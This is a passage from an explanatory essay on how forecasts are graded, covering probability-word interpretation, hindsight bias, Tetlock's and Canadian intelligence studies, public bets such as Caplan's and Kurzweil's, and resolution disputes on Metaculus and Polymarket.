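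Kent's evidence came from one phrase and a handful of colleagues. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) ran a controlled experiment on a similar set of probability words, reported in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, publishes a table that gives each of its probability words a numerical range. The researchers showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them reworded. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the report's authors intended, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence.

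Some volunteers saw only the sentences, while others could also open the IPCC's table by clicking a button. The rest saw a numerical range printed beside the word in every sentence. The middle estimates were as follows:

| Phrase | IPCC's definition | Median with no number in the sentence | Median with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
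| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When given no numbers, the typical reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Readers also differed widely. A quarter of them took "very likely" in a sentence about past temperatures to mean less than 70%. Double negatives may have confused some people, since three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained one. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

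The result for the IPCC's table suggests that Kent would have gained little by printing his own. Only 6% of readers who could consult the table gave a range for "very likely" that lay wholly above 90%, compared with 3% of those without it. Printing the ranges in the sentences helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. Budescu (2016) reports that in all his later samples the public also read the panel's statements as closer to 50% than the panel intended.

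A grader who has to turn such words into numbers should therefore do so before looking at the outcomes, using the forecaster's own definitions if there are any. Another organisation's definitions are a poor substitute. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) found that official vocabularies vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them.

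Vagueness about the event can also affect how people read the probability. The volunteers gave "likely" higher values in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a sea-level rise of four metres. Budescu and colleagues suspect that imprecision about the event caused the difference, although the events also differ in other ways, such as severity. They recommend defining an event precisely before giving it a probability.

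### Remembering old predictions

Forecasters' accounts of what they had thought at the time can settle such doubts only if they remember accurately. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested how well people remember their own predictions. They published the experiment in a journal the following year. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to Peking and Moscow, they asked Israeli university students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of a visit, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao or an agreement with the Soviet Union on a joint space programme.

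Two weeks to several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to give the same probabilities again. They told students who couldn't remember a number to give the one they would have chosen before the trip. The researchers asked whether each event had happened only after the students had done this, so that the purpose would not be obvious.

For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after several months. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities, a majority small enough to be due to chance.

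Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the median remembered probability for each original probability x, in per cent:

- If the student believed the event had happened: 54 + 0.37x
- If the student believed it had not happened: 7 + 0.63x

A student who had given an event a 20% chance would typically remember having said 61% if it happened, and 20% if it did not. If someone gives every event a 50% chance and half of the events happen, their true Brier score is 0.25. According to the two lines, they will remember having said about 73% for the events that happened and 39% for those that did not. Those remembered forecasts would score 0.11, which the forecaster could report in good faith.

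The sample was far from ideal, since only 53% of the students who made predictions were in class for the second session and some of the others replied by post. But Blank and colleagues, in a later review of hindsight bias, describe a similar result with facts instead of forecasts. In a 1977 study by Fischhoff, people who had just learned a fact, such as that the story of Aladdin came from Persia, remembered having been more confident of it than they had been.

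Fischhoff and Beyth think people start from their present state of mind, in which the outcome seems natural, and don't adjust far enough back towards what they knew before. In earlier experiments, people who had learned an outcome still answered more like people who knew it, even when told to answer as if they didn't. Asking a grader to ignore the outcome may therefore do little good, which is a further reason to doubt the difficulty ratings in Arb's audit of the science fiction writers.

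Written records prevent some of these errors, since forecasters can look up the probabilities they gave. Words can still be misread, even when they are written down. A forecaster who wrote "likely" ten years ago and now remembers having been almost sure will read the word as "almost sure". Hindsight also makes it harder for forecasters to improve. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone who gives an event a 30% chance, is unprepared when it happens, and remembers having said 50%. That person may resolve to prepare for events that seem 50% likely, and will be unprepared again when an event that seemed only 30% likely happens.

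### Tetlock's study of political experts

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who proposed the clairvoyance test, avoided both problems by writing the questions himself and collecting numerical answers in advance. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on a project that lasted almost 20 years. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism made 82,361 predictions for the project.

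*Expert Political Judgment* describes questions that each listed three possible outcomes, among which the expert divided ten points according to how likely each one was. One question might ask whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and another whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The outcomes covered every possibility and did not overlap, so exactly one had to come true. Because each question called for three probabilities, the 82,361 predictions may represent only about 27,000 answered questions.

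Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

The experts could also be compared with random guessing, which would pick each of the three options a third of the time on average. As a group, they did little better than that. About 15% of the events they said had little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of the "sure things" did not.

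A rule that simply predicted more of the same was a better benchmark. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduced a 2011 debate on Tetlock's findings, says that the average expert did slightly worse than such rules. More sophisticated statistical models did better still. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) notes that they far outperformed even Tetlock's best human forecasters, although the experts beat a group of undergraduates.

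Tetlock found that the experts' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their politics or qualifications. Using labels borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and tolerate arguments against their own views. The hedgehogs were less accurate than random guessing would have been, while the foxes were more accurate than guessing and sometimes beat the extrapolation rules, though not by much.

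Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts were filling in a survey, probably answered many questions off the top of their heads, and had no reputation at stake. This partly excuses their results, but he adds that it doesn't explain why they did so badly on their own subjects, where they might have had a model ready to use.

### "It almost happened"

Tetlock also asked what experts said when events went against them. Many of them defended the reasoning behind a failed forecast, and their defences will be familiar to anyone who has read Kurzweil's self-assessment:

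- **It almost happened.** An expert who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could point to the referendum of 1995, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.
- **Only the timing was off.** The event is still coming, and the critics should wait.
- **The conditions were not met.** The expert had assumed that a government would follow a certain policy, and it did something else.
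- **It was bad luck.** Politics is full of accidents, and an unlikely one upset a sound forecast.
- **It was the right mistake to make.** Warning of a war that does not come is better than missing one that does.

*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) gives the example of a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If the date passes without one, forecasters who gave a high probability will get a poor score, but they may be right that a single nervous officer could have caused one.

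Experts need these defences only when they are wrong. A grader who accepts "it almost happened" for failed forecasts should also ask which successful ones almost failed. The same applies to unmet conditions, since a forecast can come true even when the expert's assumptions were false.

Tetlock also rescored the forecasts to allow for possible objections that his scoring was too strict on the hedgehogs, whose bold forecasts were penalised more for a near miss. Some adjustments allowed for the difficulty of the questions, or for experts who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a disaster. The most generous, a "fuzzy-set" adjustment, gave credit for near misses by treating an outcome as partly true instead of simply true or false. According to Collins, none of these adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes.

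Suppose a hedgehog gives an event a 90% chance, a fox gives it 40%, and the event narrowly fails to happen. A strict grader records the outcome as 0, while a more generous one records a higher number because the event almost happened.

| Recorded outcome | Hedgehog's Brier score | Fox's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

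Partial credit helps the hedgehog a great deal, but it also helps the fox, who never ruled the event out. Their scores become equal only if the grader treats an event that did not happen as about two-thirds true. If only the hedgehog gets credit, because only the hedgehog asked for it, half credit is enough to equalize their scores.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether generous grading can make a poor record look good, and the result suggests that it can't when rival forecasters are graded just as generously. When a futurist publishes a hit rate without that comparison, generous grading raises the rate and readers can't tell how much it would have raised anyone else's.

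### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Mandel and Barnes studied forecasts that analysts had made as part of their job, whereas Tetlock's experts were answering a researcher's questions. The forecasts came from reports that a Canadian government intelligence unit produced between March 2005 and December 2011. The 15 analysts covered the Middle East and Africa. The internal versions of their reports gave forecasts a probability on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10, so the researchers didn't have to guess what probability a phrase like "very unlikely" stood for.

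The reports contained many statements that nobody could score, and Mandel and Barnes describe how they narrowed them down:

| Statements | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts without an "if" | 2,315 |
| Those with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Those with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Those in the final analysis | 1,514 |

The analysts classified their statements as forecasts, conditional forecasts or explanations, and their managers had the final say. Two experts from outside the division then decided what had happened. They graded separate sets of forecasts, except for 50 that both graded as a check, and they agreed on 90% of those. The last 48 forecasts excluded were made by teams or had incomplete data.

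The analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Finley's tornado forecasts show that a figure like that can be worthless, but here the events were fairly evenly divided, and always guessing the more common result would have been right only about 60% of the time. The average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes break into three parts:

Brier score = variance of the outcomes − discrimination + calibration error

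0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The variance is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate. The analysts' discrimination removed 76% of the variance. Their calibration error corresponds to a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

Most of that gap came from underconfidence. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that replacing each probability with a more extreme one, such as 90% in place of 75%, would have reduced the gap to 4.6 points. Because they chose the replacements using the same forecasts, the improvement might be smaller for new ones. They also warn other agencies to study their own records before copying the adjustment.

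About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too vague and the evidence was mixed. The graders had marked many of these as partly true or partly false. When Mandel and Barnes included them, coding the outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the Brier score rose only to 0.090.

That is reassuring, though the middling values also limit how badly a forecast can score. If all 381 unclear forecasts had scored as badly as a 90% forecast that failed, the average would have been about 0.22, not much better than always forecasting the base rate. Nothing suggests that they were anywhere near that bad, so the analysts' result remains good under any plausible grading of the unclear cases.

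### Why the analysts did better

On the same measure of discrimination, the best forecasters in Tetlock's study explained about 20% of the variance in outcomes, compared with the analysts' 76%. The difference in calibration was much smaller. The analysts' typical error was 25% lower than the experts' in Tetlock's study, which puts the experts' error at about 17 percentage points. Tetlock's experts were overconfident, while the analysts were underconfident.

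Tetlock and Mellers offer several explanations, including the shorter time frames of the Canadian forecasts. Tetlock's experts had done worst on long-range questions, which often looked five years or more ahead, whereas 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year and 59% less than six months. The best teams in a later forecasting tournament with similar time frames got Brier scores close to the analysts', which supports this explanation.

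Accountability may also have mattered. Tetlock's experts were anonymous, whereas the analysts had to defend their judgements to managers and senior officials. Mandel and Barnes think this pressure encouraged caution, especially on important subjects, where the analysts were more underconfident. Analysts also consulted colleagues before a report went out, so each forecast was partly the work of a group. The study can't separate the effects of this pressure from those of consultation.

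The most serious doubt is that the Canadian forecasts may have been easy. More than half earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which means the analyst was nearly certain and was right. Tetlock wrote his experts' questions, but the analysts chose what to forecast, and a report can include many statements that any specialist would accept. The forecasts could have been easy even though the events were evenly split between those that happened and those that did not, because "The president will stay in office" and "The president will not stay in office" are equally easy to judge and only one of them comes true.

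Mandel and Barnes had experts rate the difficulty of each forecast, and the experts put 55% in the harder group. Discrimination was only slightly worse for that group. But Tetlock and Mellers object that the experts gave these ratings after the events, when hindsight could make a hard question look easy. They also object that "harder" meant only harder than the other Canadian forecasts, so the questions in that group could still have been easy.

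A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which graders could use 2,013. Its abstract reports no support for the idea that the results were good mainly because the topics were easy. One piece of evidence is that the analysts were just as accurate in their "key judgements", the conclusions that a report presents as most authoritative. This makes it less likely that trivial statements inflated the score, although important questions are not always hard.

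The 2014 study compares the analysts' scores with the base rate, but not with the kind of simple rule that beat Tetlock's experts, which predicts that things will stay the same. A comparison with that rule would have been more useful. If the rule had scored 0.08 on the same questions, the analysts' 0.074 would be much less impressive than if it had scored 0.20.

Tetlock and Mellers accept that Tetlock's study did not show that analysts are bound to be badly calibrated. They add that the Canadian study has not shown that analysts are typically well calibrated either, and that researchers need to sample a far wider range of organisations, questions and time frames. Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track their own accuracy, so such samples will be hard to collect.

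### What checkable questions leave out

Some critics argue that questions with clear answers leave out what experts know best. In the Canadian reports, for example, 15% of the 3,881 judgements were conditional forecasts, such as what a government would do if a rival attacked, and 25% explained events that had already happened or were under way. None of these counted towards the score, although a minister may need an explanation of a crisis more than a probability.

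Conditional forecasts are easier to score than explanations. If the expert states the condition in advance, the grader can score the forecast when the condition is met and set it aside when it isn't. This also separates experts who always meant their forecast to be conditional from those who add the condition after failing. However, it leaves a smaller sample, because many of the conditions will never be met.

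A different objection, from the statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, is that forecasting tournaments are the wrong tool for rare, extreme events. They would rather use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with such events. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply defending Tetlock's research, argues that there is no need to choose between training people to estimate probabilities and making them aware of systemic risks.

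The Brier score gives little weight to rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. Someone who says 0% every year can expect an average score only 0.0001 worse than someone who says 1%. No realistic number of questions would reveal that difference, although the choice between the two forecasts could decide whether a country prepares. Tetlock and Mellers concede part of this point, writing that analysts whose only mistake was missing World War III should not expect public praise.

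Tetlock invites experts who say that his questions miss their skill to take a fair test. The economist Robin Hanson discusses what one might look like in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), but doubts that prominent academics would volunteer. Tetlock had to promise his own experts anonymity, and research funders show little interest in contests large enough to attract famous names. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner explain that a well-known columnist would also refuse, because readers already believe the columnist's forecasts, so the columnist would gain little from a good score and could lose a lot from a bad one.

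This explains why experts avoid being tested, but it doesn't show that a test would measure everything they know. As a compromise, an expert could choose the questions, as long as someone else set the grading rules and a rival answered the same questions. An expert who really has special knowledge should forecast better than the rival on at least some of them.

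## Bets, tournaments and markets with rules set in advance

Forecasters who make a bet have to agree on a question and a deadline with someone betting against them. Tournaments and prediction markets set such terms for thousands of people at once. Either way, forecasters can't decide what a vague word like "commonly" meant after seeing the outcome. People still dispute the results, and two disputes in June 2026 involved markets with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in trades.

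### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor was the first on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's public register of long-term wagers. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, agreed that the $20,000 would go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor won and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil did. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the procedure:

1. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on a three-person committee or name someone to sit for them. Those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone with a "middle ground" position.
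2. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know.
3. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each foil for two hours. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews.
4. Each judge says whether each of the four candidates is a human or a machine, and ranks them from least to most human.
5. The computer passes if at least two judges take it for a human and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the foils.

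The ranking guards against generous judges, because a judge who calls all four candidates human helps the computer meet the first requirement but must still rank one of them last.

Each session includes at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass, which could decide the bet. Suppose a computer is so convincing that the judges can only rank the candidates at random. It would meet the ranking requirement in 9 trials out of 16, or 56%. Over three trials, it would do so at least once 92% of the time, but all three times only 18% of the time. The committee will have to pick a standard, and two of its three members represent the bettors.

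Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change the rules, but only to fix ones that are inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to what Alan Turing intended when he proposed the test in 1950. If either man is unavailable, the committee can make these changes.

A computer also has to take the test, so a program that could pass today would not settle the bet until somebody organised 72 hours of interviews. Kurzweil, a committee member or the foundation can call a session before the final one in 2029, but Kurzweil or the member would have to find the money for it.

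Kurzweil declined to declare victory in 2014 after claims that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. He found the chatbot lacking and published a transcript of his own conversation with it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of such dubious claims.

Barnett (2020) put the bet to forecasters on Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. The question was still open in October 2025, when forecasters gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. Another Metaculus question asked when an AI would pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The median forecast was May 2029, and forecasters gave a 75% chance of an AI passing the test by October 2033. That implies a 50% to 75% chance before 2030. The two tests sound alike, but they have different rules, and different people may have answered.

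### Bryan Caplan's winning streak

The Kurzweil–Kapor bet will take 27 years to produce one result. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has bet much more often, and by 2022 his reported record was 23 wins in 23 bets. Barnett put his winning streak at 24 the following year in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan still had no losses in March 2024, when forecasters began predicting his open bets in Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024).

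Caplan argued on Econlib, which then hosted his blog, that one win could be luck but ten out of ten almost certainly reflects superior knowledge and judgement. When his streak reached 20, a defender on Econlib noted that the odds against calling 20 coin tosses in a row are more than a million to one, and that Caplan's bets were, on average, close to even odds. The defender also thought selection could not explain the streak, because very few public intellectuals have published 20 bets, whereas millions of people invest in shares.

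This argument rules out the possibility that Caplan had only a 50% chance of winning each bet, but not that he accepted bets only when he was almost certain to win. Even odds mean only that the two sides staked equal amounts. If he had a 97% chance of winning each bet, he would have about a 50% chance of winning 23 in a row, so a long streak would be unremarkable.

Some of his bets were safe. In one, listed in Caplan (2010), he staked $200 to win $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next US president. That bet makes sense for anyone who thinks Paul's chance is below 0.5%, and winning it shows almost no skill. His wins are also less independent than the total suggests. Caplan (2016) reported three at once, all on that year's presidential election. Donald Trump's victory settled two of them, because one opponent had bet that Hillary Clinton would win and also that Trump would concede by Saturday.

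One reader complained on Econlib (2016) that Caplan's bets were "entirely lacking in potential sting", and another wrote on Econlib (2017) that they covered too many subjects for the total to show much about his knowledge of any one. Still, somebody took the other side of every bet, often at near-even odds. If Caplan's true chance of winning was around 97%, his opponents were badly wrong. His record is good evidence that he can spot overconfident people, but weaker evidence that he could answer hard questions set by somebody else.

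Caplan's narrowest win concerned Britain's departure from the European Union. He had bet $100 that no major member would officially withdraw before 1 January 2020. After the referendum of June 2016, a reader on Econlib (2016) told him he had lost "the safest of safe bets" and should pay at once. Caplan refused to pay until Britain had left, and Britain left 30 days after the deadline.

A grader who accepted near misses, as Kurzweil does for himself, would have called Caplan's opponent essentially correct. But a commenter on Bet On It, Caplan's newsletter, argued that a loss for Caplan would have been the real technicality, because the two men had disagreed about whether the EU was close to collapse and the departure of a large member was only a measurable stand-in. On that reading, Caplan would have deserved to win even if Britain had left a month earlier.

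Caplan's bet on AI may end his streak. After ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, he agreed terms with Matthew Barnett, who was researching AI trends at Epoch AI at the time and wrote the Metaculus question about the Turing test. *AI Bet!* sets out the terms. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, and Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A− on at least five. Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies are grossly overpromised. One reader replied that anyone who always predicts failure for that reason will usually be right but will miss every technology that matters.

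Caplan grades the exams himself, although he has bet money on the result. Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out an exam and replace it with an earlier one. If Tabarrok throws out more than four, the bet is off. Mixing the AI's answers with students' answers, so that Caplan didn't know which he was marking, would have been a simpler protection.

So far, Caplan has graded against his own interest. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, published in his newsletter Bet On It, he reported that three months after the bet, GPT-4 took the exam ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, an A. He first suspected that his blog post had entered the model's training data, so he gave it a new exam from a new course. It got the highest mark in the class, he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. By February 2025, forecasters on Manifold, a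 prediction site, gave him a 7% chance of winning, a figure listed beside the question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

### The IARPA tournament

Caplan can decline any bet he dislikes, but forecasters had no such control over the questions in a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence services. IARPA posed about 500 questions on world affairs, and competing research teams submitted probabilities every day. Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe the contest in *Superforecasting*.

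The organisers wanted questions that were neither trivial nor hopeless, with a deadline and an outcome that an outsider could check. One asked whether French or Swiss investigators would find elevated levels of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. This was a different question from whether Israel would have poisoned him, which forecasters might be tempted to answer instead. Investigators might find polonium that had got there in some other way, or miss polonium that had since decayed.

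IARPA used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and averaged the scores over every day a question was open. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. A forecaster who says 60% for the first 50 days and 90% for the rest scores 0.32 a day for the first half and 0.02 a day for the second, an average of 0.17. Someone who waits until day 90 to make the same change averages 0.29. Daily scoring therefore rewards people who notice news early, and limits how much forecasters can improve their record by becoming more confident just before the deadline.

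The Good Judgment Project combined its volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records, and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. One formula for this replaces a probability p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The adjustment makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence, because each of them would be more confident if they knew what the others knew. It resembles the correction that Mandel and Barnes worked out for the Canadian analysts, but the tournament tested it on questions that nobody had yet answered.

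In the first year, the team's combined forecasts beat those of a control group by 60%. Within the project, about an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and people who worked in teams were 23% more accurate than those who worked alone. These comparisons are unusually strong evidence because the researchers assigned volunteers to conditions at random.

The project also tested whether its best forecasters were just lucky. After each year it labelled the top 2% "superforecasters", and about 70% of them stayed in the top group the next year. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have stayed. Like Warren Buffett's investors, the superforecasters were chosen before the results used to judge them, but in this case the number of people they were chosen from was known.

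A more famous but less secure finding, reported by the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius in 2013, is that the superforecasters did about 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, while the project used its best method of combining forecasts. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the forecasts were combined rather than from the forecasters' skill.

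The tournament offers little evidence about long-range forecasts, because most of its forecasts were for one month to one year ahead. Within that range, superforecasters kept much of their advantage, and were more accurate 300 days before an outcome than other forecasters were at 100 days. But the accuracy of the experts Tetlock had studied earlier fell towards chance at about five years, and he and Gardner doubt that anyone can predict world politics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. A tournament of twenty-year questions that began in 2011 would produce its first scores in 2031.

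### How Metaculus settles a question

Some Metaculus questions stay open for decades, which gives their wording more time to become unclear or outdated. Administrators can resolve a question as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if events have overturned one of its assumptions or its text has no consistent reading. Forecasters get no score in either case. Administrators can also clarify a question while it is open. If the event happens early, they can move the closing time back to before it was reported, so that nobody earns points for predicting an outcome that was already public.

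None of these powers helps much when the text is clear but no longer measures what people care about. In 2020 Metaculus opened a question about when someone would announce the first "weakly general" AI system. To qualify, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition;
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns;
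- do better than 75% of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

In 2020 this was a sensible way to define a vague idea, since no system could do such different things. Developers then built general systems by training language models on huge amounts of internet text, which fits the criteria badly. That text probably contains far more than ten SAT exams, nobody had much reason to teach the models an old video game, and the Loebner Prize stopped running. A system can therefore fail to qualify even if it writes software and discusses philosophy, and a system that meets all four conditions might be useless for most work.

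Forecasters on this question have had to predict how fast AI would improve, whether anyone would run the tests, and how strictly the administrators would interpret the limit on exams. Changing the criteria would bring the question closer to what people now mean by general AI, but it would be unfair to those who had forecast the old version. Metaculus can instead open a second question and keep grading the first under its original criteria, though readers who see only the first question's title may still misunderstand it.

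### How Polymarket settles a dispute

On Metaculus a disputed ruling costs forecasters points. On Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events, it costs them money. Each contract pays $1 if its outcome wins and nothing otherwise. In its documentation, Polymarket describes how traders learn which outcome has won:

1. After the event or the deadline, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, usually $750.
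2. Others have two hours to dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the outcome stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A first dispute leads to a new proposal. If someone disputes that too, the question goes to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA.
4. The holders debate for 24 to 48 hours on Discord, a chat platform, and then vote for about 48 hours.

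Polymarket can publish "additional context" during this process, but its rules forbid it from changing a question's fundamental intent. Each UMA token carries one vote, and trading continues during voting. Devor (2026) explained in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an article in the financial magazine Barron's, that voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners.

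Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had led to a vote in the previous twelve months. But it runs so many markets that more than 1,150 had gone to arbitration in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025, according to Chepkova (2026) in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*.

Better wording might not prevent most of these disputes. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones. The best model identified the disputed markets with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from incomplete evidence and conflicting reports. But the models may have been poor at spotting loopholes, so the result does not prove that the rules were clear.

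### Two disputed outcomes in June 2026

Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. The company sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. That day, Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reported that 98.6% of the voting power then backed "No". One trader claimed to have lost $500,000. The Defiant (2026) called it an $85 million dispute.

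A market needs a cut-off for evidence, or a "No" could never be final, but that cut-off can be later than the deadline for the event. A few extra days for evidence to appear would have settled the Strategy market the other way. Traders who had correctly predicted the sale lost because of a rule that Polymarket stated only after the deadline.

The other market concerned a "permanent peace deal" between the United States and Iran, with a deadline of 15 June. Trading on this and other possible dates had reached $345 million by that day, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). The rules called for an agreement that clearly signalled a "lasting end to hostilities", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). The two governments had announced a memorandum of understanding,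 and the token holders ruled that it qualified.

Both sides could cite the memorandum to support their case. It declared an "immediate and permanent end of military operations", but also committed the two countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Two days after the deadline, Trump told reporters that he would resume bombing if he didn't like the result.

Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* reports that losing bettors also disputed the date. They point out that the terms required a signed agreement, or public confirmation by both governments that they had signed one, and that the official signing took place on 17 June. Trump had written on 14 June that the deal was "complete", which does not necessarily mean it was signed. If Ynet describes the terms correctly, the losing side had a stronger case on the date than on the word "permanent". Ynet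 puts trading in the 15 June contract alone at $177 million.

### Voters with money on the result

The losing bettors also accused the voters of having a stake in the outcome. One bettor, Omer Aganihu, calculated that 7 of the 565 voters held 50.3% of the votes and that all seven voted "yes". He also linked at least three accounts that had voted "yes" to bets on "yes".

Aganihu lost money on the market, so he isn't a neutral source. His figures also don't show that the seven decided the result. The Block reported during the vote that more than 99% of the voting power was behind "yes". If that share held, at least 98% of the votes outside the seven also went to "yes". But the smaller holders may not have judged the question independently. They lose tokens for voting with the minority, so they have a reason to follow the large holders whatever they think of the memorandum.

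This effect was also strong in a market on whether Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. According to Devor, the price of "yes" rose to 96.5 cents without any fresh news of a conversation, apparently because someone with about a tenth of the votes had announced support for "yes" on Discord. For a few days, traders were predicting how the voters would decide rather than whether the conversation had happened. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved "no".

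Investigations by two newspapers support the charge that voters often bet on the questions they decide. Devor examined a random sample of 50 votes and found that in 36 of them some voters held bets on the market. In every case, those voters voted the way they had bet. A Wall Street Journal analysis, which Chepkova summarises, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts but found a direct stake in only about one dispute in five. The gap is too large to be sampling error, so the two analyses probably identified stakes differently.

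Someone who sincerely thinks the answer is "yes" would both bet and vote that way, so a vote that matches a bet does not prove dishonesty. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. He has also argued in DL News that token holders want their tokens to keep their value, which manipulating results would destroy.

That defence depends on how much they stand to gain. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that UMA is designed to make buying enough votes cost more than any profit from corruption. In May 2026, UMA's voting tokens were worth about $46 million in total. Markets like the one on Iran attract several times that amount in trades, although this overstates the possible profit because traders can buy and sell the same contract many times. Trying to buy half the tokens would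 also push up their price, but nobody needs to buy half if smaller holders follow a few large ones.

AI systems could replace the voters. Wen and colleagues gave models the evidence available before each of 259 disputes was settled, and the best model agreed with the final result in 90% of cases. But people accuse the voters of getting results wrong, so agreement with the final result is a poor test of a replacement. A fairer test would use disputes in which later evidence established what happened.

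### What fixed rules leave open

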